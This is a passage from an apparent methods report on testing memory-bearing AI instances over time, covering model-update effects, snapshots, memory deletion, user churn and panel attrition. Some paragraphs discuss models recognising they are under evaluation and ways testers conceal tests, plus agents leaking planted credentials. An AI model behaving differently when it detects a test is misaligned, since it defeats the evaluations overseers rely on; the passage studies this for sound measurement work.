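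Their second experiment avoids this problem because it needs no judge. The researchers planted unique strings in credential files and checked whether a tool-using agent exposed them in its answers, files or tool calls. They filled the agents' memories with 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens (word pieces) of routine developer work and ran 20 probes. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on the OpenClaw platform but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. With 20 probes, that is a difference of only four violations, but the rise across all seven combinations is good evidence that the trend isn't just an artefact of the judge.

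The study measures safety violations, and an agent that leaks more passwords isn't necessarily better at hacking. It also follows a few long histories rather than a sample of users, so it can't estimate an exceedance share. A tester could still use the same method to measure capability by replacing the probes with capability tasks and the synthetic streams with snapshots of many real instances.

### Separating a model update from memory growth

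Suppose a developer updates the base model in summer, and the exceedance share rises from 2% in spring to 3% in autumn. The updated model, the extra half-year of memory, or both may have caused the rise. If the tester has snapshots from both rounds and can still run the old model, they can test each model with each round's memory. The numbers below are invented for a panel of 2,000 instances.

| | Spring memory | Autumn memory |
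|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| New model | 2.4% | 3.0% |

Write $P_{jk}$ for the share with model $j$ and memory $k$, where 0 is old and 1 is new. The rise then splits into three parts:

$$P_{11} - P_{00} = \underbrace{(P_{10} - P_{00})}_{\text{model update}} + \underbrace{(P_{01} - P_{00})}_{\text{memory growth}} + \underbrace{(P_{11} - P_{10} - P_{01} + P_{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

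The update alone adds 0.4 points and memory growth alone adds 0.3. The remaining 0.3 points are the interaction, which appears only when the new model has the new memory. For example, over the summer an instance may have saved a long script that the old model couldn't run correctly.

A tester who skips one of the mixed cells has to assign the interaction arbitrarily to either the update or memory. If the only mixed cell tested is the new model on the spring memory, the update seems to account for 0.4 points and memory for 0.6. If it is the old model on the autumn memory, the update seems to account for 0.7 and memory for 0.3.

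The snapshots also show which instances changed and why. The following pattern would produce the four shares above, assuming enough repeat runs to remove the noise.

| Instances | Old model, spring memory | New model, spring memory | Old model, autumn memory | New model, autumn memory | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | above | above | above | above | Capable throughout |
| 13 | below | above | below | above | Gained through the update |
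| 11 | below | below | above | above | Gained through memory |
| 6 | below | below | below | above | Needed both |
| 5 | above | above | below | below | Lost through memory |
| 5 | above | below | above | below | Lost through the update |
| 1,930 | below | below | below | below | Never capable |

The interaction estimate uses only six instances. Even with no noise, its standard error is 0.12 points, so a tester would need a much larger panel to measure the interaction well.

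In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) filled in a table like this with real models. They gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the same 48 synthetic histories and had each write its own notes. Each model then answered 160 questions per history, using either its own notes or the other model's.

| | Notes written by Llama | Notes written by Qwen |
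|---|---|---|
| Llama answers | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen answers | 33.9% | 47.2% |

In a switch from Llama to Qwen, for example, accuracy eventually rises by 9.6 points, with the model contributing −3.7, the notes +9.9 and the interaction +3.4. A test immediately after the switch would show a decline, even though Qwen reads the original histories much better than Llama does (91% against 71%). The main problem was that Llama's notes left out too much. In a calibration run, they kept 64.5% of the required evidence, while Qwen's kept 85.6%.

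Both sets of notes came from the same histories, so the 9.9-point gain reflects better note-taking, not more experience. In a deployed system, the new model would have written some of the notes in the autumn memory, so "memory growth" would combine the effects of more use and better note-taking. A tester can separate the two by taking another snapshot just before the update, when all the notes are still the old model's.

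The size of the interaction also depends on how the system stores its memories. When Goyal and Ray had the models fill in a fixed set of fields instead of writing free notes, swapping the writer changed accuracy by only 0.04 points on average.

A model can also pick up habits from old memories. In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), models took over half-finished series of tasks along with the previous model's full history. A weak model shopping online gained about 35 points after inheriting a stronger model's history, partly because it copied the stronger model's detailed search queries. Strong models generally did worse with a weaker model's history. The new model's score on the spring memory may therefore understate how well it will do once it has built up its own history.

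A model's caution can also look like a lack of ability. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that, given the complete history, one frontier model completed only 75% of tasks, while three other models completed all. The transcripts show that it recalled the right amounts but did not act on them without a supervisor's confirmation. The study ran each model with the complete history as a control, which reveals this kind of difference.

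### The same update on different instances

An average effect of +0.4 points can hide large gains and losses. In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose applying one fixed change to several user states and measuring each result separately. Their example is a statistics tool that starts requiring an extra setting. A light user's agent fails once and recovers, but a power user's agent has notes and saved skills built around the old version, so the change can break several reports that used to work.

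In Qian and colleagues' simulation, an agent that repaired its tool calls after an error failed none of the tasks it had previously solved for the light user, but half of those it had solved for the power user. The numbers were constructed for a position paper and illustrate how to calculate the measure, not how often real agents break. They also examined 15 public benchmarks and found none that held a change fixed, varied the user's stored state and measured the effects on other parts of the agent.

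A tester with a panel of snapshots can test an update on real user states instead of invented profiles. If the tester applied the update to every snapshot and reported results separately for small and large memory stores, the results would show whether the update helps heavy users or mostly breaks what they have built.

### What copying doesn't solve

A snapshot of someone's memory store is a file of personal data. Writing for a law firm in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) note that saved memory may legally resemble an ordinary database, with duties of access, correction, deletion, retention and security. California's privacy law also covers inferences that a system draws to profile someone. The same duties would probably apply to an archive of snapshots. If an owner asks for deletion, the tester may have to remove that instance from every earlier round. Owners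 who refuse permission from the start also add to attrition.

Owners may also not know what they are agreeing to share. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial assistants 83 personal details about invented users. ChatGPT's visible memory contained 40% of them, but direct questions retrieved 71%. Gemini and Copilot displayed none after ordinary conversations, although both had stored some. An outside evaluator who asks volunteers to export their visible memory will therefore get an incomplete copy, and only the developer can make a full one.

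Some of an agent's abilities depend on things outside its memory. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, leaves the state of outside services and the contents of the file system out of its checkpoints. Live network connections are also difficult to copy, so *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps them in a separate process that its checkpoints exclude. A bookkeeping agent restored without the company's accounts would score too low. If the copy still has working passwords, it could send real emails or pay real invoices. The tester can build a replica of the tools and files, but has to save that replica too. Otherwise, a change in the accounts between spring and autumn will look like a change in the agent.

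Blocking writes to memory doesn't keep the test out of the platform's logs. Anthropic keeps transcripts of agent sessions until the customer deletes them. If later training uses such logs, the test questions could reach the next model. The safest option is for the developer to run the copies on a separate system.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's platform notes in the model's instructions whether each memory store is read-only, which could reveal the test to an instance that can normally write. A tester can avoid this by attaching a duplicate store with ordinary write access and deleting the duplicate after each question.

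The test questions are harder to disguise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a detector classified 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations with GPT-5.2. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations, so tasks written in the style of an owner's usual requests might be less obvious. But the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that recognition may be unavoidable when the task is rare in real use, as many dangerous tasks are. If the same model recognises the test equally often in both rounds, the effect largely cancels out. If a new model is better at spotting tests, the four-cell table will count the resulting difference as part of the model update.

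Copying also takes more storage when the personalization is in the weights. Adapters of 100 megabytes are no problem, since 2,000 of them take up 200 gigabytes. But a fully retrained model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so copying 2,000 of them would take 280 terabytes per round.

Stored weights also work only with the base model they came from, so the mixed cells are hard to fill. *RPMem* (2026) studies a memory stored as numbers, which a small adapted component translates for the base model. The memory worked with a different base model only after the researchers adapted that component. When they moved from a 4-billion to an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 85% with the old rule for updating memory and 91% with a rule trained for the new model. A low score in a mixed cell may therefore reflect a poor conversion rather than a weak model.

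### Deleting the test afterwards

A tester who can't copy an instance might test it live and then delete the test from its memory. This often leaves traces, because memory systems write new notes from old ones. In one run described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model produced 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversation turns. Deleting a message leaves the memories derived from it in place, and one popular memory program, mem0, also saved the text of deleted memories in a history table.

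Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *AfterDeleteBench*. They gave one agent a secret code, let the system write a summary, and deleted the original message. A matched control agent never received the code. A single question recovered the code from the first agent in about two-thirds of cases and never from the second. The summaries copied messages word for word, which makes recovery easy, but three models also reconstructed 62% to 99% of codes when only the separate parts and a rule for joining them remained.

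Searching for related entries helps only partly. In *MemCut* (2026), a language model picked ten further conversation turns to delete for each secret, but 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable from the rest. Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by rebuilding every summary that had used the deleted message, but this requires a complete record of each summary's sources, which their benchmark had by design.

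Commercial products vary widely in how much they reveal after deletion. Jarin and colleagues deleted everything from accounts trained on ordinary conversations, then asked direct questions. The answers revealed personal details at rates of 26.7% for ChatGPT, 23.8% for Copilot, 13.4% for Replika, 0.6% for Claude and 0% for Gemini. Owners can also easily delete less than they intend. According to OpenAI, deleting ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't delete the past chats behind it.

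All these experiments tested for facts. A lesson such as "try every combination with a short program" may be even harder to remove, because nothing in it shows that it came from the test.

### Temporary chats

Many assistants offer a chat mode that saves nothing to memory. If the mode also stops the assistant from reading its memory, the test measures much the same base model for every user instead of their personalized assistants. Apart from noise, the exceedance share is then near 0% or 100%.

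ChatGPT worked this way until recently, but OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* now describes two options. An unpersonalized chat ignores memory, custom instructions and plugins, while a personalized one can use them. Neither creates or updates memories. In *ChatGPT*, Zahn (2026) traces the change to release notes from late August 2026 and reports finding both options on a free German account, although the notes mentioned only paid plans.

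The personalized option is close to a read-only test, and an outside evaluator could run it with volunteers without the developer's help. But it keeps no copy of the instance's state, so the tester can't rerun the instance later or combine its old memory with a new model. If the owner saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can draw on. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days, and its safety features may use limited information from earlier conversations, so a test about hacking could still affect the assistant's later responses.

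### New questions linked by old ones

School examiners write a different version of the test for each sitting so that students can't rely on remembered answers. To compare two versions, they include some of the same questions in both. If two groups do equally well on the common questions but the second group scores five points lower on the rest, the examiners conclude that the second version is harder and add five points to that group's scores.

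This method fails if instances remember the common questions. Suppose a panel scores 60% on everything in spring and hasn't improved by autumn. The new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, so the panel again scores 60% on them. But it remembers some of the common questions and scores 65% on those. The tester wrongly concludes that the panel has improved from 60% to 65% and that the new questions are five points harder.

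The tester can solve this by comparing the two versions of the test on instances that have seen neither. With even a few hundred snapshots, the tester can run both versions on the same copies and measure directly how much harder one is. The two versions then don't need any common questions when the tester uses them on live instances. A saved method, such as the short program that solved nearly every Game of 24 puzzle, can still contaminate the results because it works just as well on questions the instance has never seen.

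## Churn among users and tenants

Churn, in which users and tenants leave a service while others join, changes the population whose exceedance share the tester wants to know. Testing a saved copy keeps the test from changing an instance, but doesn't stop the instance's owner from leaving. An owner who stays but stops cooperating is still part of the population, so the tester is only missing a score. The tester should try to estimate that score, but shouldn't invent one for an instance that no longer exists.

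### Four ways to lose an instance

When an owner deletes an account between the spring and autumn tests, the instance ceases to exist. It is no longer part of the population, so it has no autumn score. If the owner lets the tester keep a spring snapshot, the tester can still run it, but the result describes the spring population.

An instance can also go dormant, and whether it then counts as having left depends on how the tester defines "active". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month. Under this rule, someone who uses the chatbot every other week would be active about half the time, and a tester would repeatedly record the same instance as leaving and then joining. A 90-day window avoids most of this. If the capability is dangerous, dormant instances should also be reported separately,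 because their memory stores still exist and their owners can reactivate them with one message.

Some owners keep using an instance that the tester can no longer test. If an owner withdraws consent, the instance still counts toward the exceedance share, but its score is missing. Switching memory off is a mixed case, because the instance also loses whatever its memory added. An outside evaluator who relied on exported memories has nothing left to test, but a developer can still run the base model with the owner's remaining settings.

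Finally, a tenant can cancel and take all its users along, which changes the population abruptly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 instances are above the threshold, and 120 of those are channels in one company that share a saved skill. If that company cancels, the share above the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.8%, although no remaining instance has changed.

| Event | In the population next round? | Next score | What the tester should do |
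|---|---|---|---|
| Account deleted | No | Doesn't exist | Count a leaver |
| Instance dormant | Depends on the definition of active | Exists if the definition keeps it in | Apply one definition throughout and record returns |
| Consent withdrawn | Yes | Missing | Estimate it |
| Memory switched off | Yes | Available to the developer | Test without memory |
| Tenant cancels | No | Doesn't exist for any of its instances | Count leavers, but as one event in the standard error |

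### Leavers, stayers and newcomers

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 instances, 2% are above the threshold. Over six months, 30% of the population leaves, and only 1% of those that leave are above the threshold. The same number of new instances join.

| | Instances | Above in round 1 | Above in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 7,000 | 170 (2.43%) | 245 (3.5%) |
| Leavers | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | |
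| Newcomers | 3,000 | | 15 (0.5%) |
| All active instances | 10,000 in each round | 200 (2.0%) | 260 (2.6%) |

The exceedance share has risen by 0.6 percentage points. A fixed panel would overstate this rise even if it contained every instance from round 1. The measured rise would be 1.07 points if the tester compared the survivors with their own earlier results, and 1.5 points if the tester compared them with the whole first panel.

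Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the first population that leaves and $\nu$ the fraction of the second population that is new. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the stayers' shares above the threshold in the two rounds, $L$ is the leavers' share in round 1, and $E$ is the newcomers' share in round 2. Then $P_1 = (1-\lambda)S_1 + \lambda L$ and $P_2 = (1-\nu)S_2 + \nu E$, and subtracting gives

$$P_2 - P_1 = (S_2 - S_1) + \lambda(S_1 - L) - \nu(S_2 - E)$$

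In the example, the three terms are 1.07, 0.43 and −0.90 points. Matched survivors measure only the first term. Comparing survivors with the whole first panel adds the second, so the departure of weak instances looks like growth. No comparison within a fixed panel includes the third term, because the panel has no newcomers. (If instances can go dormant and come back, $E$ has to cover the returners too.)

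The matched figure of 1.07 correctly measures whether existing instances are becoming more capable, but not how much the share rose overall. The share would have risen by 1.5 if nobody had joined. Because 3,000 did, 1.5 is two and a half times the true rise.

In a fast-growing service, the panel can show a rise while the share of capable instances across the whole service falls. If 12,000 newcomers had joined instead of 3,000, with the same 0.5% above the threshold, the share would have fallen to 305 out of 19,000, or 1.6%, but both panel comparisons would still have shown a rise. The number of capable instances would still have grown from 200 to 305, so a tester worried about misuse should report the count alongside the share. If a developer started giving every new account a library of ready-made skills, newcomers might be stronger than stayers, and the panel would instead understate the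 rise.

### How fast people and businesses leave

Published retention figures vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Ramp, which manages business spending, reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that around 4% of its customers paying for OpenAI cancelled each month in early 2026. The rate for Anthropic was nearly identical. At a constant 4%, about 39% of tenants would leave within a year. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid for OpenAI, so many businesses that drop one assistant probably still have another, but the cancelled instance no longer counts toward the developer's exceedance share.

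Anthropic gained business customers faster than it lost them. One in five businesses on Ramp paid for Anthropic, up from one in 25 a year earlier, so most of its business customers must have joined within that year. A panel of tenants drawn a year earlier would have represented only a small part of them.

Figures for individual models look much worse. *State of AI* (2026) studies OpenRouter, a service that gives its mostly technical users access to many companies' models. Even in the best groups, such as people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, only about 40% were still using the model in the fifth month, a loss of about 17% a month. But this figure measures use of a single model, so anyone who upgraded to a newer one counts as lost. A personalized instance can survive an upgrade with its memory intact, so 17% overestimates churn. Some of the lost users also came back. Among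 people who first used DeepSeek R1 in April 2025, the proportion using it rose again around the third month.

In May 2025, 80% of one week's desktop ChatGPT users returned the next week, up from 58% about 27 months earlier, according to data from YipitData published by the investment firm Bond. If the other 20% had left for good every week, fewer than one user in 100,000 would remain after a year. Most of them must have only skipped a week, so a short activity window mainly measures dormancy rather than permanent departure.

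Revenue retention doesn't measure how many customers stay. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, but that figure compares what existing customers spend over time, and it could be that high even if many of them had left.

A tester needs to know what fraction of personalized accounts disappears each month, and whether those above the threshold are more likely to stay. None of these figures measures either. The calculations below assume 5% a month, which is close to Ramp's rate for businesses but is a guess for consumers.

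### Whether heavy users stay longer

The second term of the formula is zero if strong and weak instances are equally likely to leave. Strong instances may be less likely to leave, because a user who has built up a useful memory store has more to lose, but the evidence for this is indirect.

In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The older group was 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Claude also rated the older group's conversations as successful about 5 points more often. This second gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and 4 points with added controls for model, use case and country.

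Longer-term users may have more success because they have learned to use Claude better, or because early adopters were more skilled from the start. Anthropic also names "survivorship bias", because it doesn't observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped. Success in a conversation depends on the user as well as the instance, so the gap between longer-term and newer users doesn't directly measure capability. To find out whether heavy users stay longer, a developer would have to sort new accounts by their use in the first month and follow all of them, including the ones that leave.

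In the same report, personal use across the whole population seems to have moved differently from personal use among longer-standing users. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it rose from 35% to 42% of all conversations on Claude.ai, partly because a wave of sign-ups brought in more casual users. People who had signed up a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. A fixed panel drawn in November would have missed the people who joined in that wave, and might even have shown personal use falling.

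OpenAI tracked a 0.1% sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of kinds ever tried can't go down, so the message count is better evidence. If the average leaves out people who had stopped by then, part of the rise in messages reflects who stayed rather than changes in individual use. Still, more use gives a memory feature more to save, so a six-month-old instance probably differs from a new one.

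### Dropout when owners have to do the work

Studies that require effort from the owner can lose participants within a day. In *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory*, Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025) tested a chatbot with long-term memory on seven volunteers, who were asked to chat with it for about ten minutes a day for five days and fill in questionnaires afterwards. Three of them stopped after the first day.

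Three of the seven participants quit, but with so few people, the true dropout rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. All four who finished singled out the chatbot's recall of earlier conversations as important to the personalization, but nobody knows whether those who quit would have agreed.

In *Optimizing Response Burden in Panels*, Hoogendoorn and Sikkel weigh the extra data from more frequent questioning against the people it drives away. Longer surveys also drove people away in Wang and colleagues' pilot. In trials with a Dutch household panel, about 0.5% of members left each week, which would add up to 23% in a year. On rough assumptions, Hoogendoorn and Sikkel concluded that households should fill in the spending questionnaire only every other week. An evaluator who asks owners to paste in test prompts faces the same trade-off, but a developer who tests snapshots avoids it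 because owners have nothing more to do once they have agreed.

### A panel that shrinks and ages

In Hoogendoorn and Sikkel's simplest model, every member has the same probability $p$ of staying from one period to the next, so a fraction $p^k$ remains after $k$ periods. With 5% churn a month, a panel of 2,000 shrinks to $2{,}000 \times 0.95^{12} \approx 1{,}080$ members after a year.

In the earlier example of a rise from 2% to 3%, the standard error of the change was 0.32 percentage points for a full panel of 2,000. With the 1,080 members left after a year, it is 0.43, not much better than the 0.49 for two fresh samples of 2,000. After about a year and a half, the panel would have 817 members and no advantage over fresh samples. If the correlation fades with time, the advantage disappears sooner. To have 2,000 members left after a year, the tester would have to start with 3,700.

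Rotation limits the loss because each instance stays in the panel for less time. Over three months, 5% monthly churn removes only 14% of the instances due for a retest. But schedules that bring instances back after a break lose more. With the quarterly 2-2-2 schedule, half the sample is due to reappear a year later, but at the same churn rate only 27% of the sample would.

The panel's remaining members also get older, while the population's average age can stay the same. In a service of constant size with 5% monthly churn, the average age of instances stays at 19 months. After a year, the survivors of a panel drawn today will average 31 months, and instances created since the draw will make up about 46% of the population. If memory makes instances more capable, the panel will show a rise even if capability in the population is constant.

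Hoogendoorn and Sikkel call their own assumption of equal churn unrealistic. They think it more likely that some members would stay for life and others would leave very quickly. Suppose half the panel leaves at 1% a month and the other half at 9%, which still averages 5% at the start. After a year 1,209 members are left, more than the simple model predicts, so the standard error is smaller. But 73% of them now come from the half with the lower churn rate. If newcomers replace the leavers like for like, the population is still split evenly, so the panel has become less representative of it.

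### Weighting by usage records

Missing scores are easier to handle if the tester knows something about the missing instances. A developer can correct for dropout using the same account records that can make its regression estimates more precise, provided that owners who withdraw from testing still allow their records to be used.

Suppose all 2,000 members of a panel are still active in autumn, but 800 owners have withdrawn consent. The numbers are invented.

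| Use | Panel members | Tested in autumn | Above the threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 500 | 450 | 27 (6%) | 1.11 |
| Light | 1,500 | 750 | 9 (1.2%) | 2 |

The raw share is 36 out of 1,200, or 3.0%. This is too high if the missing instances resemble the tested ones with the same level of use, because heavy users are overrepresented among those tested. The weight at each level of use is the number of panel members divided by the number tested, so a light user's instance counts as two. The weighted count is $27 \times 1.11 + 9 \times 2 = 48$ out of 2,000, or 2.4%. Unequal weights reduce precision slightly, so the 1,200 results are about as precise as 1,125 equally weighted ones.

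*Calibration and XGBoost reweighting to reduce coverage and non-response biases* (Castro, Rueda and colleagues, 2024) applies a more refined form of reweighting to a health survey in Andalusia, which interviewed people four times during the pandemic and added new participants each time. A machine-learning model first uses each person's earlier answers to estimate their probability of answering again, and respondents who had been unlikely to answer get larger weights. The researchers then adjust the weights until the sample matches known population totals. They cite several studies in which the choice of predictors generally mattered more than the choice of machine-learning method.

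The tester should weight the instances remaining in the panel to represent only instances that are still active. If the weights also cover deleted accounts, the result will partly describe instances that no longer exist.

Weighting can't correct for a reason for leaving that isn't in the records. Perhaps some owners withdrew because their instance had suddenly become good at finding flaws in software and they didn't want anyone to look. If 27 of the 800 untested instances are above the threshold, 24 of them belonging to light users, the true count is $36 + 27 = 63$, or 3.15%. The weighted estimate of 2.4% is then further from the true rate than the raw estimate of 3.0%.

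Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) explain in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that the panel alone can't show whether dropout depends on the unseen scores. They also warn that filling each gap with the member's previous result can introduce substantial bias. In a capability panel, this would mean assuming that none of the missing instances had changed.

### What a fresh sample reveals about the missing instances

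Testing new instances alongside the panel provides the missing information. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) shows how much can be learned about dropout from such additions. In that paper the new units come from the original population, whereas a fresh sample of AI instances comes from the current one, which includes newcomers. A developer can tell stayers from newcomers by checking which instances were already active in round 1. In the population of 10,000 above, a fresh sample of 2,000 would contain about 1,400 stayers, 49 of them above the threshold, and 600 newcomers, 3 of them above it. Only the stayers can stand in for missing panel members, and members that were deleted don't need a stand-in.

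Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 members in the panel with 800 withdrawals were above the threshold in spring. Of these, 24 were retested in autumn and 16 were not. A fresh sample of instances active in both rounds gives an autumn share of 3.15%, equivalent to 63 of the panel's 2,000 members. Since 36 of the retested members were above the threshold in autumn, 27 of the missing ones should be too. Let $a$ be the unknown number of missing instances that were above the threshold in both rounds.

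| | Tested again | Not tested again |
|---|---|---|
| Above both times | 20 | $a$ |
| Crossed upward | 16 | $27 - a$ |
| Crossed downward | 4 | $16 - a$ |
| Below both times | 1,160 | $757 + a$ |

Deng and colleagues describe the general problem as seven constraints for eight cells. The panel and the fresh sample determine everything except $a$.

The count rose from 40 to 63, or 1.15 points, whatever the value of $a$, so the tester can measure net change without having to explain why owners withdrew. Gross change depends on $a$. The whole panel had 31 crossings if $a$ is 16, and 63 if $a$ is 0.

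To settle on one value, the tester has to add an assumption. Hirano and colleagues' additive model, as Deng and colleagues present it, supplies one. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if an instance is above the threshold in spring and autumn, and let $W$ be 1 if the tester can test it again. The model is

$$\log\frac{\Pr(W=1)}{\Pr(W=0)} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 Y_1 + \alpha_2 Y_2$$

If $\alpha_2$ is zero, dropout depends only on the spring result, which the tester has seen. If it isn't, dropout depends on the autumn score, which nobody has seen for the missing instances. The fresh sample lets the data decide between these cases. The model does rule out any extra effect of a particular combination of the two results. In the table, this means that spring and autumn results have the same odds ratio in both columns:

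$$\frac{20 \times 1160}{16 \times 4} = \frac{a\,(757 + a)}{(27-a)(16-a)}$$

The solution is $a \approx 13.8$, which gives about 35 crossings in all, or 1.8% of the panel.

Deng and colleagues tested the additive model on 500 simulated datasets, each with 10,000 panel members and 5,000 new ones. Dropout depended on both the first and second results, as the model assumes. For one group, the true probability of a positive second result was 57%. The additive model estimated this accurately, while a model that ignored the unseen result gave about 63%, and none of that model's 500 intervals contained the true value. When the researchers made dropout also depend on the combination of the two results, the additive model's estimates were badly wrong too.

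Such a combination is plausible for AI instances, because an owner alarmed by a sudden new skill is reacting to the instance's move from below the threshold to above it, not just to a high score. Deng and colleagues suggest adding a term $\alpha_{12}Y_1Y_2$, fixing it at several plausible values and checking whether the conclusions change. In the example, values of −1 and +1 give about 33 and 40 crossings, so the estimate of gross change is fairly robust here, even though an effect of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7.

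Chance is a bigger problem when the capability is rare. If the fresh sample contains 2,000 suitable instances, its estimate of 3.15% has a standard error of 0.39 points, so the number of missing strong instances is 27, give or take 8. The gap between the fresh sample's 3.15% and the weighted panel's 2.4% is only about 1.3 standard errors. A tester could easily attribute it to chance and keep using the wrong weights. A clear gap could also arise because earlier tests changed the panel, which requires a separate check.

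The tester also needs to be able to test the fresh instances. If an outside evaluator recruits volunteers for both samples, owners with something to hide may avoid both, and the two results could agree and still be wrong. For the same reason, replacing each lost member with a willing new one brings the panel back to 2,000 members but doesn't remove the bias. Deng and colleagues note that such substitutes tend to resemble the people who stayed.

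A fixed panel needs a separate fresh sample to correct for dropout and show how newcomers differ, while a rotating panel already includes one. Deng and colleagues point out that a new group's first interview serves as a fresh sample for the older groups, as long as the agency picks each group at random and asks the same questions. If half of a 2,000-instance sample is new each round, 1,000 instances are fresh. At 5% monthly churn and quarterly rounds, about 860 of them would have been active in the previous round and could help correct for dropout. The other 140 or so would show how newcomers differ.

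## Separating real growth from contamination and choosing a design

After the first round, a rotating panel contains some instances that have taken the test before and some that haven't. If the retested instances do better, the earlier test may have helped them, but they have also survived since the last round, and survivors may be stronger for reasons unrelated to testing.

Churn alone can produce a large gap between a panel and a fresh sample. In the earlier population of 10,000, 3.5% of the instances that stayed were above the threshold in round 2, compared with 0.5% of newcomers and 2.6% of all active instances. A panel of stayers would therefore be 0.9 points above a fresh sample even if no test had changed an instance. If earlier tests had also added 0.5 points, the gap would be 1.4 points, and the tester couldn't tell from that figure how much came from contamination.

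Comparing the panel only with freshly sampled instances that were already active in round 1 keeps newcomers from affecting the gap between the two groups. It doesn't remove the effect of owners who have withdrawn consent since then, because the remaining panel members may not be typical of everyone who stayed with the service.

### How a Dutch panel separated the two effects

In *Can I Use a Panel?*, Das, Toepoel and van Soest (2007) worked out how far survey data can separate the effect of an earlier interview from the effect of dropout. They used an internet panel that represents the Dutch population aged 16 and over. Some members answered a question twice, months or years apart, and a new random sample answered it for the first time in the later round.

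Let $q$ be the share of retested people who answer yes in the later round, and $f$ the share in the new sample. Let $s$ be the share of the retested people who would have said yes if nobody had asked them before. Then

$$\underbrace{q - f}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{(q - s)}_{\text{effect of the earlier interview}} + \underbrace{(s - f)}_{\text{effect of dropout}}$$

Nobody can observe $s$, but the dropout rate limits what it can be. If a fraction $w$ of the original sample stayed, $f$ is a weighted average of $s$ and the unknown share among the dropouts, which has to be between 0 and 1. So

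$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{f-(1-w)}{w}\right) \le s \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{w}\right)$$

These bounds require only that both samples are drawn at random from the same unchanging population and that any refusals at a first interview are also random.

One question asked whether people knew what campylobacter (a food-poisoning bacterium) was. In 2003, 19.3% said yes. Two years later, 28.1% of the retested people and only 21.9% of the new sample did. Since 81.2% of the original sample had stayed, $s$ could be as high as $21.9/0.812 \approx 27.0\%$. The earlier interview therefore accounts for at least 1.1 points of the gap, but sampling error could easily explain a lower bound that small.

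To get a single figure, Das and colleagues had to assume something about dropout, and they tried three versions. Dropout might have nothing to do with the later answer, or nothing to do with it among people who gave the same first answer. Or it might shift the share by the same amount in both rounds, in which case the first round shows how large the shift is. The choice made little difference to the three questions with a significant gap:

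| | Campylobacter | Cross-infection | A pension-information foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between interviews | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Dropped out | 18.8% | 18.8% | 10.7% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 6.17 | 6.71 | 5.20 |
| Effect of the earlier interview, bounds only | 1.10 to 24.27 | −7.92 to 15.24 | 3.85 to 15.87 |
| Effect of the earlier interview, with an assumption about dropout | 5.85 to 6.17 | 5.88 to 6.71 | 5.20 |

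Only the pension question gives significant evidence without any assumption about dropout, mainly because fewer people had left.

All three are knowledge questions. Das and colleagues suggest that being asked led some people to learn more before the next survey. A fourth knowledge question, on salmonella, showed no significant effect, but 97% of people already said they knew what it was. The ten questions about behaviour, facts, attitudes and expectations showed no significant effect either, but their standard errors were about 1.5 to 4 points, so the test could have missed small effects. The journal version, *Nonparametric tests of panel conditioning and attrition bias in panel surveys* (2011), found the same pattern across two household panels, though in a few examples the assumption about dropout changed the estimate. Van Landeghem (2014), in *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel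 Conditioning*, adapted the method to check whether trends in people's stated utility were genuine.

A capability test is more like a knowledge question than an attitude question, so the Dutch result gives testers reason to expect contamination, but it doesn't show how much.

The bounds are also hard to use when a capability is rare. Unless $q$ is greater than $f/w$, they can't show that earlier testing raised the share. If the fresh share is 3.0% and 10% of the owners in the panel refuse a retest, the retested share must exceed 3.33%. If 40% refuse, as in the earlier example of withdrawn consent, it must exceed 5.0%.

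### An untested reserve

A developer with a full list of instances can run a cleaner test. In round 1, it draws the panel and a second group, the untested reserve, at random from the same list. It tests only the panel in round 1 and both groups in round 2. Both groups have faced the same churn and the same model updates, and neither contains newcomers. They differ only in that the panel has taken the test before, so the difference between their round 2 shares estimates the contamination:

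$$\hat C = \hat p_{\text{panel},2} - \hat p_{\text{reserve},2}$$

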